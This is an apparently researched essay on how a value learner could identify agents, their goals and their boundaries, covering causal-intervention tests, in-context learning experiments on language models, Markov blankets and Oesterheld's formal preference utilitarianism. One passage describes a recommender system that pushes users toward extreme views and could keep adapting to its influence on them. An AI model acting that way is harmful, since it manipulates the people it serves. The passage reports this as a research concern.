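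Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between two mechanisms *terminal* if it passes both checks. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent, so the procedure also counts the agents. It finds no agents if no mechanism responds to any other.

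The result identifies what an agent cares about, but not how much. A value learner would learn that the mouse wants cheese, but would still need something like inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much warmth the mouse would give up for the cheese.

The arrows between mechanisms can also reveal influence that an ordinary causal graph hides. A system that recommends online content might push its users towards extreme views, because people with such views click more predictably. Researchers had proposed to prevent this by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. In the ordinary graph, the system then gets no reward for changing someone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers fitted the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model's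 predictions, and so the system's policy. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people, even though its designers had meant to remove any reason for it to do so.

### When the procedure gets the right answer

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true arrangement of agents, decisions and utilities under five assumptions. In plain words, they are:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
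- Every agent responds to every change in the way that is best for its own utility, given that the other agents do the same.
- An agent that is indifferent between several rules always picks the same one, so it never changes its rule without a reason.
- Nothing except a decision has a rule that passes both of the cutting checks.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way, and the agents can take account of the change.

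The proof uses most of these at once. In it, a decision has two options and can affect a utility. The experimenter rewires every step between the decision and the utility so that the utility is 1 if the agent chooses the first option and 0 if it chooses the second. The agent chooses the first. When the experimenter reverses the connection, the agent chooses the second, so its rule has changed in response. The experimenter then disconnects the decision from everything that follows it. All rules are now equally good, so an agent that changes its rule only with a reason stops responding.

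This half of the proof shows that the procedure won't miss a decision. The other half shows that it won't mistake anything else for a decision, which follows almost directly from the fourth assumption, that only decisions can pass the test. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the procedure still finds a decision but may produce false positives. Under these conditions, the model must include the utility or a variable on the path to it. That variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and the experimenter must be able to change it in a way that alters the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to.

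The third assumption is harder to satisfy with real animals than it looks. A mouse may keep facing the side where the cheese usually is, out of habit or curiosity, even when its movements no longer affect where it ends up. Its response would then persist after the second cut, as the marble's does, and the procedure would classify the mouse as not making a decision.

The second assumption requires perfect responses, which few real systems give. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and found that most were not fully goal-directed, even relative to their own abilities. Interpreting the mouse experiment also depends on this assumption. The experiment shows that cheese matters to the mouse, but we can conclude that the mouse wants it only if we assume that the mouse chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann's minus-sign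 problem therefore remains even when we intervene on a system instead of only observing it.

If the first assumption fails, the procedure can merge two agents that share a goal, or miss an agent. Kenton and colleagues describe a case in which one agent's decision directly affects a second agent's utility but not its own, while the second agent's decision affects the first agent's utility. The first agent can still benefit from its choice of policy, because the second agent adapts to that policy. Reputations and threats work similarly. But because the first agent's decision does not directly affect its own utility, the procedure labels that decision as chance.

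### Thermostats and trained policies

A thermostat turns the heater on when the room gets cold. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the cooling unit, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

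They draw the same conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the policy stays fixed, and only retraining in a changed environment would produce a different one. The training process is therefore an agent, but the trained policy generally is not. Here they disagree with Orseau and colleagues, who used AlphaGo's policy network as an example of an agent. If someone changed the rules of go so that the player with less territory won, the fixed network would still try to gain more territory.

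The test can also distinguish the driver of the drifting car from the lane-keeping software. Suppose an experimenter reversed the steering, so that turning the wheel left moved the car right. A driver who knew about the change would adjust, probably after some practice. Ordinary lane-keeping software would correct in the wrong direction until an engineer changed it. The driver therefore passes the test alone. The software passes only together with its designers, though software that recalibrated itself might pass without them.

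Including the creation process raises the question of whose goal the experiment has found. For the thermostat, the sensible answer is the designers', but the question is harder to answer for living things. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' online summary, the researcher Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant that fights is acting on a desire to save its queen. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, as the thermostat reflects a decision by its designers.

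This answer is a problem for a value learner, which would have to trace the reflex back to evolution and could end up serving evolution's "preferences" instead of the animal's. Everitt suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", whose agency is not merely inherited from the process that made them. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably would not. He described this idea as half-developed.

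### Models that adapt within a conversation

The conclusion about fixed policies is harder to apply to language models. A model's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay the same while people use it, but its behaviour depends on everything in the conversation so far, which may include information about how its actions work.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models can do reinforcement learning in this way, without any change to their parameters. After each attempt at a task, the model receives a numerical reward, and its next prompt contains all its earlier attempts and their rewards. With this method, models improved at arithmetic puzzles, creative writing, simulated science experiments and olympiad-level mathematics, and did worse when the rewards were missing.

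They also describe an earlier experiment by Laskin and colleagues (2023) that comes close to moving the cheese. A network learned to choose between options with unknown payoffs, then faced new problems in which the best options were the opposite of those in training. Its choices still improved with experience, even though its parameters were fixed.

Other experiments cast doubt on how much the rewards matter. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, gave a model records of its earlier attempts at programming tasks and simulated science experiments, but changed the rewards attached to them. In separate conditions, they reversed the scores so that the best attempts looked like the worst, replaced them with random values, or left them out. The model improved in every condition, and its progress was nearly the same with random rewards or none as with true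 ones. Reversing the scores slowed it only slightly.

Six small and mid-range models then received fixed sets of five earlier attempts at programming tasks. Across 360 combinations of model and task, true rewards helped more than both random and reversed ones in only 14, or 3.9%. In another 133, the earlier attempts helped, but true rewards didn't outperform both alternatives. In the remaining 213, the earlier attempts didn't help at all. A further test suggests that much of what looked like learning from rewards was closer to imitation. When a model saw ten earlier programs without any scores, the share of its new programs that matched one of them rose from 16.3% to 34.3%.

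This is good evidence that numerical rewards in the prompt have little effect on what the tested models do, but weaker evidence that the models ignore the consequences of their actions. The prompts also described the task, and a model whose goal was to write a working program should have ignored a score that contradicted the description. A better test would change what an action does and tell the model about the change.

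Arghal and colleagues came close to this with their grid world. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to collect a key first. It collected the key in all 100 runs, compared with 17% of runs in a version without the door, where the key was useless. Removing the door resembles the cut that separates ends from means, and the result suggests that the key was mostly a means. The model was still somewhat drawn to the key, however. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key.

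Whether the model changed its policy between the two versions depends on what counts as the policy. The map was part of the model's input, so a single fixed rule, "fetch the key if there is a door, and otherwise go straight to the goal", could cover both versions. Under that description, the policy did not change. But by the same argument, humans would never adapt either, because everything that has happened to a person could be treated as input to one fixed rule the person was born with.

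The conclusion about trained policies therefore holds best for systems like the go network, whose inputs contain no information about rule changes. It may not apply to a model that can read about a change and act on it. Such a model partly meets Everitt's condition for humans, since it adapts without retraining. How far it meets the condition has to be tested, and experiments so far cover only simple tasks and a few kinds of change.

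### Deciding what counts as a mechanism

The same uncertainty affects the whole method. MacDermott, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, later joined colleagues in criticising it for leaving the term "mechanism" undefined. Their example of a mouse and cheese has essentially the same causal structure as the one on the ice, but they describe it without labelling any variables as mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent in only one of the two descriptions. They also object that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer, when degrees of agency would fit Dennett's view better. Carey made a similar point about mechanisms and concluded that the definition mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

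Everitt replied that repetition provides a natural way to make the distinction. The paper's example is a player who repeatedly chooses between options, like the arms of a slot machine, and receives a payout each time. The player's rule in the second round depends on the first payout, which depended on the machine's odds. If the graph omits the first round's events, an arrow remains from the odds to the player's later rule. This arrow between mechanisms summarises ordinary learning, and the modeller needs to know only what happens in each round.

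This works well for a mouse that an experimenter puts back in the middle square every time. Outside the laboratory, someone must decide where one round ends and the next begins. People can also change their policy halfway through, after a single surprising event, which makes it harder to distinguish an event from a rule.

Even when the variables are clear, the number of experiments can be very large. Zachary Kenton estimated in a reply that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But ruling out an arrow with the procedure as written requires testing every combination of values for all the remaining variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 380 ordered pairs and 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations to test for each. Faster procedures exist, though they usually need further assumptions. Kenton also suggested merging variables to reduce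 their number. He expected this to preserve the finding that some agent is present, but not the number of agents or which variables count as their decisions and utilities.

Everitt thought it hardly mattered how demanding such experiments are, because the work's main value is in clarifying concepts. That is a fair defence of the definition, but a value learner would still have to carry out the experiments or find a substitute.

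### What an adaptable agent must know

An agent can adapt well to a change only if it understands what the change will do. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study agents that are told about each change in their environment but cannot retrain. They prove that if such an agent does nearly as well as possible after every one of a large set of changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The closer its performance is to optimal, the more accurate the model must be, and an optimal agent's model is exact.

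The proof recovers the agent's model from the points at which its decision changes. For example, suppose a forecaster scores a point for guessing correctly whether it will rain. An experimenter who controls the weather announces that she will make it rain with probability m and otherwise let the weather take its course. If the natural chance of rain is r, the total chance is m + (1 − m)r, and the forecaster should switch to guessing rain once this passes one half. A forecaster who switches at m = 0.375 must have estimated the natural chance at 0.2, since 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Similar experiments on clouds and air pressure would reveal how the forecaster thinks they affect the rain.

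The theorem covers almost all decision problems in which the agent's choice doesn't affect the environment that determines its score. This includes guessing the weather but excludes the mouse's movements, which change where the mouse is. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to problems where the agent's choice does affect the environment. They also require the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model.

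Experiments appeal to a value learner because they can reveal what an agent believes as well as whether it adapts. But the proof assumes the experimenter already knows the agent's utility function. If the forecaster minded missing a storm more than raising a false alarm, she would switch earlier, and an experimenter who didn't know this would think she expected more rain than she did.

### Experiments on people

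Kenton and colleagues regard humans as perhaps the clearest example of agents. People usually change their behaviour when they learn that their actions will have different consequences, and it is easy to tell them so. The method should therefore easily show that a healthy adult is an agent, but it is much harder to use it to find out what the adult wants.

Suppose a value learner has to determine whether the driver in the earlier example cares about staying in her lane or only about avoiding a crash. The experimenter would have to test her where leaving the lane couldn't cause a crash, perhaps on an empty airfield with lanes painted on the ground. If she still adjusted to changes in the steering to stay between the lines, staying in lane would seem to matter to her for its own sake. But she might instead be following a habit, trying to impress the experimenter, or doubting that the airfield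 was really empty, and the experimenter would have to rule out each of these explanations too.

Experiments can't test many links at all. For example, no experimenter could, or should, change what keeps someone's children healthy to see how the parent responds. Asking people what they would do avoids this problem, but people don't always act as they predict.

A lack of response is also hard to interpret. Someone who doesn't change their behaviour may not care about the outcome, may not have noticed the change, may not believe it, or may be unable to adapt. A patient with severe memory loss might forget every change the experimenter described and so never adjust. The patient would fail the test but still plainly want company, food and freedom from pain. A value learner that used the test to decide whose preferences count would leave out some of the people who most need its help.

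Ordinary life provides changes that no experimenter arranged, such as price rises, road closures and new laws, and the people affected usually hear about them. A learner could watch how those people respond, but several things tend to change at once. Kenton and colleagues assume access to experimental data and leave to future work the question of when observation alone would be enough to discover an agent.

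## Does a Markov blanket show where an agent ends?

A value learner that can't run experiments could look for boundaries in the statistics of what it observes. One such boundary is a *Markov blanket*. Once the blanket's state is known, what lies inside it is statistically independent of what lies outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in the 1980s to simplify probability calculations. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) treated it as the physical edge of a living thing.

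### What a blanket separates

Suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold or warm. A lizard's skin matches the weather 90% of the time, and a nerve inside the lizard matches the skin 90% of the time. The nerve then matches the weather 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so it carries information about the weather. But an observer who already knows that the skin is cold will put the chance of cold weather at 90%, whatever the nerve is doing. The skin is a blanket between the nerve and the weather. If s stands for the variables outside, b for the blanket and z for the variables inside, the general condition is:

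p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) · p(z | b)

Pearl worked with networks of variables joined by arrows, like the causal graphs of the car and the mouse. In such a network, a variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables its arrows point to) and its children's other parents.

The reason for including the other parents is less obvious. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, give the example of a knee reflex. A doctor's hammer can make a patient's leg kick, and so can a command from the patient's brain, because both act on the same neurons in the spine. The two causes are normally independent. But once an observer knows that the neurons fired, learning that the doctor didn't use the hammer makes it more likely that the patient moved on purpose. The hammer is therefore in the blanket of the brain's command,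 although it isn't part of the patient.

### Friston's simulated soup

Friston argues that Markov blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces act only over short distances, because things far apart can then affect each other only through whatever lies between them. His main example is a living cell, whose membrane separates the chemistry inside from the world outside.

He divides the blanket into *sensory states*, which the outside influences directly, and *active states*, which it doesn't. The outside affects the sensory states, these affect the inside, the inside affects the active states, and the active states affect the outside again. This is close to the loop of observation and action that inverse reinforcement learning assumes.

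Friston also argues that any system with a blanket will appear to work out what is happening outside it and act to preserve itself, if its behaviour settles into a stable long-run pattern. His proof shows that the internal and active states tend to reduce *free energy*, a quantity that statisticians minimise when they approximate Bayesian inference. The proof shows only that we can describe the system as making inferences and preserving itself.

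Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles to show a boundary forming. Each particle had a position, a velocity and three chaotically changing quantities that represented its chemistry. Particles influenced the chemistry of others within one unit. They repelled each other strongly at close range, but attracted each other weakly if their chemistry was synchronized. Friston prevented a random third of the particles from influencing the chemistry of others.

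After 2,048 simulated seconds, he recorded which particles had influenced which during the last 256. The matrix A has a 1 in column i and row j if particle i influenced particle j at any point in that period, and otherwise a 0. From it he built a second matrix:

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

Here A marks each particle's children, Aᵀ marks its parents, and AᵀA marks the other parents of its children. B therefore links each particle to the members of its Markov blanket.

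Friston then used the *principal eigenvector* of B to choose the interior. One way to find it is to give every particle a score of 1, replace each score with the total score of the particles that B links it to, rescale the results, and repeat until the scores stop changing. The highest scores belong to the most tightly connected cluster. Friston took the eight particles with the highest scores as the interior. Any other particle that B linked to one of these eight belonged to the blanket, and he classified it as sensory or active according to whether the outside influenced it. This put 38 particles in the blanket and left 82 outside.

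The result looked rather like a cell, with a small core inside a layer of active particles and the sensory particles at the surface. Friston then tested whether activity in the core could predict movement outside. For five of the 82 outer particles, the connection was stronger than any he found after reversing the outer particles' movements in time, which destroys real connections. The cluster fell apart when he stopped either the core, the sensory or the active particles from influencing their neighbours' chemistry.

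Neither test shows that the cluster is an agent. Friston himself compares the correlations to those between two pendulum clocks that the physicist Christiaan Huygens saw fall into step because they hung from the same beam. One clock's swing can be predicted from the other's, even though clocks don't want anything. The damage test shows that the parts hold each other in place, but the stones in an arch do that too.

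Bruineberg and colleagues object that Friston made several choices that the simulation did not justify. He decided in advance that the interior would have eight particles, and assumed that the system had settled by the time he stopped it. He also counted only chemical influences, so the matrix left out the forces exerted by particles that couldn't affect the chemistry of others. They also find it unsurprising that the blanket surrounds the core, since the particles are tightly packed and interact only at short range.

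### Too many blankets

Suppose ten variables are arranged in a line and each depends directly only on its neighbours. Variables 3 and 7 form a Markov blanket around variables 4 to 6, and variables 1 and 9 form one around variables 2 to 8. The line contains 54 blocks of consecutive variables shorter than the whole line (ten single variables, nine pairs, eight runs of three and so on). Each of these blocks has a blanket, and all but three have other variables beyond it.

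Friston's eigenvector gives the highest scores to the variables in the middle of the line, but someone still has to choose how many of them to include in the interior. If we choose two, the method returns variables 5 and 6, and if we choose four, it returns 4 to 7.

Bruineberg and colleagues make the same point with a network of 20 variables. Choosing a different variable as the inside produces a different blanket, so we have to decide what is inside before we can find the blanket. They also point out that half a cell has a blanket.

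Friston accepts that there are many blankets. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of its cells. He suggests that living things might have the blankets with the lowest entropy, whose states vary least. But a stone varies even less, so he adds that living things move through many states while returning to a limited range of them. He calls this answer speculative.

*Understanding agency through Markov blankets* makes a similar point about rocks, which have fairly clear boundaries but aren't agents in any sensible meaning of the word. Machines cause the same difficulty. Bruineberg and colleagues mention earlier work that applied Friston's mathematics to an engine with a centrifugal governor, a mechanical device that keeps the engine's speed steady. According to that work, the engine performs the same kind of inference that Friston attributes to living things.

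Having a Markov blanket therefore can't be enough to make a system an agent. At most, blankets can supply candidates for a further test, such as whether a goal explains a candidate's behaviour. In the example of the drifting car, the driver, the lane-keeping software, and the driver and car together could each have a blanket, so the learner can't tell from the blankets which of the three it should serve.

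Once a learner has the right blanket, it has much of what it needs to infer preferences. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, point out that the statistics of sensory and active states over time determine the system's policy, which is the probability of each action given what the system sensed beforehand. They also determine how the environment responds to each action, so this description of the system is specific to one environment.

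### Agents that move and replace their matter

Friston (2013) denied that a candle flame could have a blanket, because moving gas destroys any pattern among its molecules almost at once. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that cell membranes, which were supposed to be different, have the same problem. Cells constantly break down and rebuild their membranes, and the slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its entire membrane about every four to ten minutes. If the variables in the model are the states of particular molecules, a blanket drawn around the slime mould will soon be out of date, even though the organism is still there.

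In Nave's view, cells are more like candle flames than pendulums, because their matter keeps changing. She considers using larger-scale variables, such as the parts of an organism that perform particular functions, which can persist through this turnover. But someone must first identify those parts, and she doubts that the blanket then adds much.

Alternatively, each variable could describe what is in a small region of space at a particular moment. It then doesn't matter which molecules are there, but movement becomes a problem. Abram Demski (2023) made an argument to this effect in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, crediting Sam Eisenstat. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a summary of his position that he commented on, illustrates the argument with a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions, depending on what it senses.

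If the boundary encloses both possible paths, it will always contain some empty air. If it encloses neither, the grasshopper will be outside it after the hop. Enclosing just one path fails whenever the grasshopper takes the other.

Waiting to see which way the grasshopper hops doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the whole probability model, which includes both hops. Once an observer knows the value of every variable, no uncertainty remains, so any set of variables is trivially a blanket. The model could instead have a variable for "the grasshopper at this moment", wherever it is, but to define that variable, the modeler would already have to be able to pick out the grasshopper.

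Demski was mainly responding to the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, who tries in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* to define the boundaries of organisms in a way that would help make AI safe. Critch calls his concept an "approximate directed (dynamic) Markov blanket".

The researcher John Wentworth replied that Demski's definition was too narrow. Demski had assumed that a blanket must be a set of variables in the original network, but Wentworth would allow any random variable that makes one part of the world independent of another, even a complicated function of all the original variables. For example, "the temperature and light at the grasshopper's skin" has a value in every possible state of the world, whichever way the grasshopper hops. Demski accepted this and marked his post as no longer endorsed, explaining that he had made an unnecessary assumption about how blankets must relate to a causal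 model.

Wentworth then defended part of the argument that Demski had given up. He wrote that if we don't know where the agent will be, we presumably don't know which function of the variables is the blanket either, so the simplest version of the idea lacks some information about where the agent is. Demski disagreed, because someone can know that conditions at the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

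Demski's answer preserves the definition, but a value learner also needs a way to search. A world of 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million sets of variables. If the learner must instead consider every yes-or-no function of those variables, there are 2 to the power of 2²⁰, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Many of these functions have nothing to do with agents. The wider definition also allows a variable that records everything inside a region. Once that variable is known, nothing inside remains unknown, so the inside is trivially independent of the outside.

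Demski reported that Eisenstat was only somewhat satisfied with the reply. A blanket made of original variables inherits the network's arrows, which show what flows in and out. A blanket made from arbitrary functions of the variables might have no such arrows, which would make it unclear which parts of the blanket are the agent's observations and which are its actions. Another commenter suggested building a simpler causal model on top of the detailed one, so that interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other. That might restore the arrows, but the discussion ended without a method for finding such a model.

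### Is the boundary in the world or in the model?

Bruineberg and colleagues make a more general objection by distinguishing *Pearl blankets*, which belong to a scientist's model, from *Friston blankets*, which are supposed to be real boundaries. They argue that finding a Pearl blanket in a model does not establish that a Friston blanket exists.

Bruineberg and colleagues find that much of the literature confuses using a Markov blanket to describe a system's boundary with treating the blanket as the boundary itself. In 2018, for example, Allen and Friston write that a Markov blanket can describe the boundary between a system and its surroundings. A page later, they write that the system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". Bruineberg and colleagues call this *reification*, the mistake of treating something abstract as if it were concrete.

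The knee reflex shows how a Markov blanket can wrongly include things outside the patient's body. If the brain's command counts as internal, the doctor's hammer is part of the patient's blanket. We could instead treat the spinal neurons as internal and the leg movement as an action. But a bystander's kick could also move the leg, so the kick would then be part of the blanket.

Adding detail to the model moves the boundary but doesn't settle where it should be. In reality, the hammer hits a tendon, and a nerve signal from the leg then reaches the spine. If the model includes these steps, that nerve signal replaces the hammer in the blanket of the brain's command. An even finer model could include the chemicals at the nearest synapse or the ions passing through a channel in a neuron's membrane. The available data also limit how detailed the model can be. For example, a brain scan that averages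 activity over small blocks of tissue can't be used to model individual neurons.

Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that supporters of Markov blankets face a dilemma. They can treat blankets as modelling tools, which is uncontroversial but doesn't show where agents really end. Or they can treat blankets as parts of the world, but then they need further assumptions about reality, and their conclusions about where agents end rest mostly on those assumptions.

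The journal published dozens of replies alongside the paper. Kiefer and Hohwy (2022), in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, deny that using blankets to describe the boundaries of organisms is a mistake of this kind. They appeal to structural realism, the view that a successful model can be right about the structure of the world even if it leaves out much else. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that the distinction is helpful but think it is too sharp. They see a continuum between treating blankets purely as tools and treating them as real.

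*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) draws on the difference between observing and intervening. To work out what its own actions have caused, a thinking system needs a picture of where it ends as well as of the world. The commentary therefore places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". A value learner might use a person's own sense of where they end as evidence about the boundary, but it would need to find the person first.

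The idea of a Markov blanket comes from networks without loops or time, but living things continually affect their surroundings and respond to them. *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) argues on mathematical grounds that these interactions connect the inside to the outside so thoroughly that real blankets are highly unusual.

Even without loops, the past can prevent a boundary from acting as a blanket. The temperature deep inside the lizard depends on how warm its skin was an hour ago, and so on the weather then, which is related to the weather now. The skin's present temperature therefore doesn't make the lizard's core temperature independent of the present weather, although the skin's whole history would. Beck and Ramstead define blankets over histories for this reason. Their definition works best if each part of the boundary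 responds directly to only one side, as Friston's sensory and active states do. If a single variable responds to both, knowing its history can link the two sides, just as knowing that the spinal neurons fired links the hammer to the patient's intention.

This objection is consistent with the example of 54 blankets, which assumed that only neighbours depend on each other directly. Measurements of a real system at one moment may instead show connections between almost everything. A learner may therefore find far too many blankets or none at all, depending on how it models the data.

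The philosopher Andy Clark had already argued in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017) that a living agent can have several boundaries at once and that these can change over time. As Bruineberg and colleagues describe his view, finding a blanket in a model still indicates some kind of boundary in the world.

Clark's position is easier to defend than the claim that each agent has one true boundary, but a value learner must still decide which boundary to use for which purpose. Two models may fit the same observations equally well but attribute a kick to different agents. Even if one of them is correct, as a realist would say, the learner still needs a way to tell which.

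### Letting the boundary move

Beck and Ramstead propose a method for finding boundaries that change. Unlike Friston in 2013, they think a flame can have a Markov blanket. As a fuse burns, the boundary between burnt and unburnt material moves along it, and their method can follow that boundary without tracking any particular piece of matter.

They agree that blankets alone don't identify objects, since every tiny part of a system has one at every moment. Searching through all of these blankets is impractical, and allowing them to move adds many more. So they look for the division of the system that gives the simplest account of how the whole behaves.

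Their algorithm starts with detailed measurements, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse. It assumes that a few large-scale variables drive all of these measurements: s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the object's interior. In the version they tested, with constants left out, these change from one time step to the next as follows:

s′ = A₁s + A₂b + noise

b′ = A₃s + A₄b + A₅z + noise

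z′ = A₆b + A₇z + noise

The A's are matrices that the algorithm learns from the data. The equation for s′ doesn't include z, and the equation for z′ doesn't include s, so the object and its environment can affect each other only through the boundary.

The algorithm also labels each measured element at each moment as environment, boundary or object. An element's measurements depend only on the large-scale variable that matches its label. Labels can change, but an element can't go from object to environment without first being part of the boundary.

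To fit the model, the algorithm repeatedly estimates the labels from its current guess about the large-scale variables, re-estimates those variables from the labels, and updates the rules that govern both. It can settle on a poor answer, so Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score. The score rewards a good fit to the data and penalises unnecessary complexity.

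They tried the algorithm on four simulated systems. The table shows the main results for three of them.

| System | What the algorithm labelled as the object | What it labelled as the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, five hanging balls that pass on each other's momentum | The swinging balls, on whichever side they were | Balls moving fast for a moment after a collision |
| A burning fuse | The flame | The front and back of the flame |
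| The Lorenz attractor, a point that moves chaotically between two loops | The point while near the left loop | The point while crossing between the loops |

In the cradle, the object passes from one side to the other even though the balls on each side stay there. An older method with fixed boundaries had found a single object centred on the middle ball, regardless of how the balls moved. The flame is a better demonstration because the algorithm followed it along the fuse and detected when it went out. A fixed set of variables is unsuitable for these kinds of change.

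But the algorithm didn't always give the same answer. In another common solution for the cradle, the stationary balls were the boundary, the moving ball on one side was the object and the moving ball on the other side was the environment. Beck and Ramstead point out that people see the cradle both ways. With the fuse, the algorithm sometimes labelled the burnt section as the object, although the solution with the flame scored better.

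The Lorenz attractor consists of one moving point, so it has no separate environment to find. The labels divide its behaviour into two phases, which Beck and Ramstead suggest reading as one object that changes its identity.

Something similar happened with the fourth system, a simulation in which a random soup of particles forms a cell-like structure with a membrane and a nucleus. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm found five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. It separated the nucleus from the membrane without anyone pointing them out, but it also treated the early and late forms of the nucleus as different objects. A value learner that did the same with a person might conclude that one driver was two agents, one alert and one drowsy, which is the opposite mistake to merging two people who share a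 car.

None of these systems contained anything we would normally call an agent, so the tests show that the algorithm can find moving objects, but not that it can find someone with preferences. Beck and Ramstead write that a blanket merely indicates a possible way to divide a system into two interacting parts, "and nothing else". They consider a label good if it helps with prediction and gives a compact description, and they don't claim that the labels have any deeper metaphysical significance.

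The most compact description may also fail to single out the agent that matters. In a recording of motorway traffic, it might well represent each driver and car as one object, because the two travel together. A learner that inferred preferences from that object's movements would get the combined figure of 2.94 for staying in lane, instead of the driver's own 0.85.

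## Must the agent be located first, or can location and values be inferred together?

A method that settles the boundary first can't use what it later learns about preferences to correct that boundary. If the most compact description puts a driver and her car inside one boundary, later evidence about what she wants can't separate them. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) also settles boundaries first. It scores patterns in space and time with a measure from information theory and treats those that score above zero as entities, regardless of their preferences.

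In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) has no separate step for locating the agent. He treats everything as a possible agent and asks what preferences each thing has. Things that aren't agents should turn out to have no preferences. He wanted to make preference utilitarianism precise. This is the ethical theory that the best outcome is the one that satisfies preferences most, added up over everyone who has any. Economists had already formalized the theory, but they started from a list of agents with known utility functions, as if the agents stood outside the physical world.

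### Every set of cells is a candidate

Oesterheld models the world as a *cellular automaton*, a collection of cells that are each in one of a few possible states. A fixed rule determines the cells' states at each time step from their states at the previous one. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off depending on their neighbours. Nothing in such a world is labelled "agent", and our intuitions about people and animals don't help much in finding one.

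A *structure* is any finite set of cells together with their current states. The cells needn't be next to each other. A *history*, h, is everything that happens in the world from the first time step onwards, and a utility function u gives each history a number. For every structure, Oesterheld uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each utility function is:

P(u | str) = P(str | u) · P(u) / P(str)

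Here "str" stands for a structure at a particular time step. Without the time step, two identical structures that occupied the same cells at different times would have the same utility function, and neither could care about itself in particular.

P(u | str) is hard to interpret because a purely physical world contains the structure but no separate "true intentions" behind it. Oesterheld, inspired by Dennett's intentional stance, imagines that someone chose the structure, and equates "this structure has the goal u" with "whoever chose this structure wanted to maximise u". P(str | u) is then the probability that a roughly rational chooser with that goal would put those cells in those states at that time. P(u) is the prior plausibility of the goal itself, which Oesterheld suggests should be higher for simpler goals.

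The formula reflects how someone might study an unfamiliar organism, by putting it in different surroundings and seeing what it tends to cause. An outcome is weak evidence of what the organism wants if almost anything else would have caused it too. Entropy, for example, increases nearly everywhere, so we don't normally conclude that an animal wants more of it. A chooser who wanted more entropy could pick almost any structure. Since the probabilities of all the structures that could occupy the same cells add up to 1, each would get only a small probability.

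### A world of three cells

Three cells that can each be on or off form eight possible structures. Suppose there are only two utility functions. One is a "don't care" function, which gives every history the same value and has a prior probability of 0.9. The other represents some goal and has a prior of 0.1. A chooser who doesn't care picks each structure with probability 1/8. A chooser with the goal picks the most suitable structure half the time and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random.

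If the cells do form the most suitable structure, the probability of the goal is:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.125) = 0.05 / 0.1625 = 0.31

By the same calculation, the probability of the goal falls from 10% to 6% for any of the other seven structures, compared with a rise to 31% for the first. The calculation doesn't require deciding beforehand whether the three cells are an agent.

### Adding everything up

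Oesterheld defines a structure's welfare as the average of all the utility functions, weighted by their probabilities:

W(str) = Σ P(u | str) · u(h)

The sum runs over all utility functions u. If achieving the goal is worth 1, and both failing and "don't care" are worth 0, the most suitable structure in the example has a welfare of 0.31 when the goal is achieved and 0 when it isn't. Oesterheld doesn't present this as an estimate of some hidden true welfare, since he thinks that there is no such thing. The value of a whole history is:

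V(h) = Σ Σ W(str)

The outer sum runs over all time steps and the inner one over all structures that exist at each step.

Each structure exists for a single time step, so the method needs no rule for whether today's driver is the same agent as yesterday's. But it counts a long-held preference more times than a brief one. Tomasik (2006) defends a similar rule in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, under which a being that wants something for a billion years counts for far more than one that wants it for a millisecond. He acknowledges that the rule might make helping old people more important than helping young people, if the old have held their preferences for longer.

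### What Oesterheld concedes

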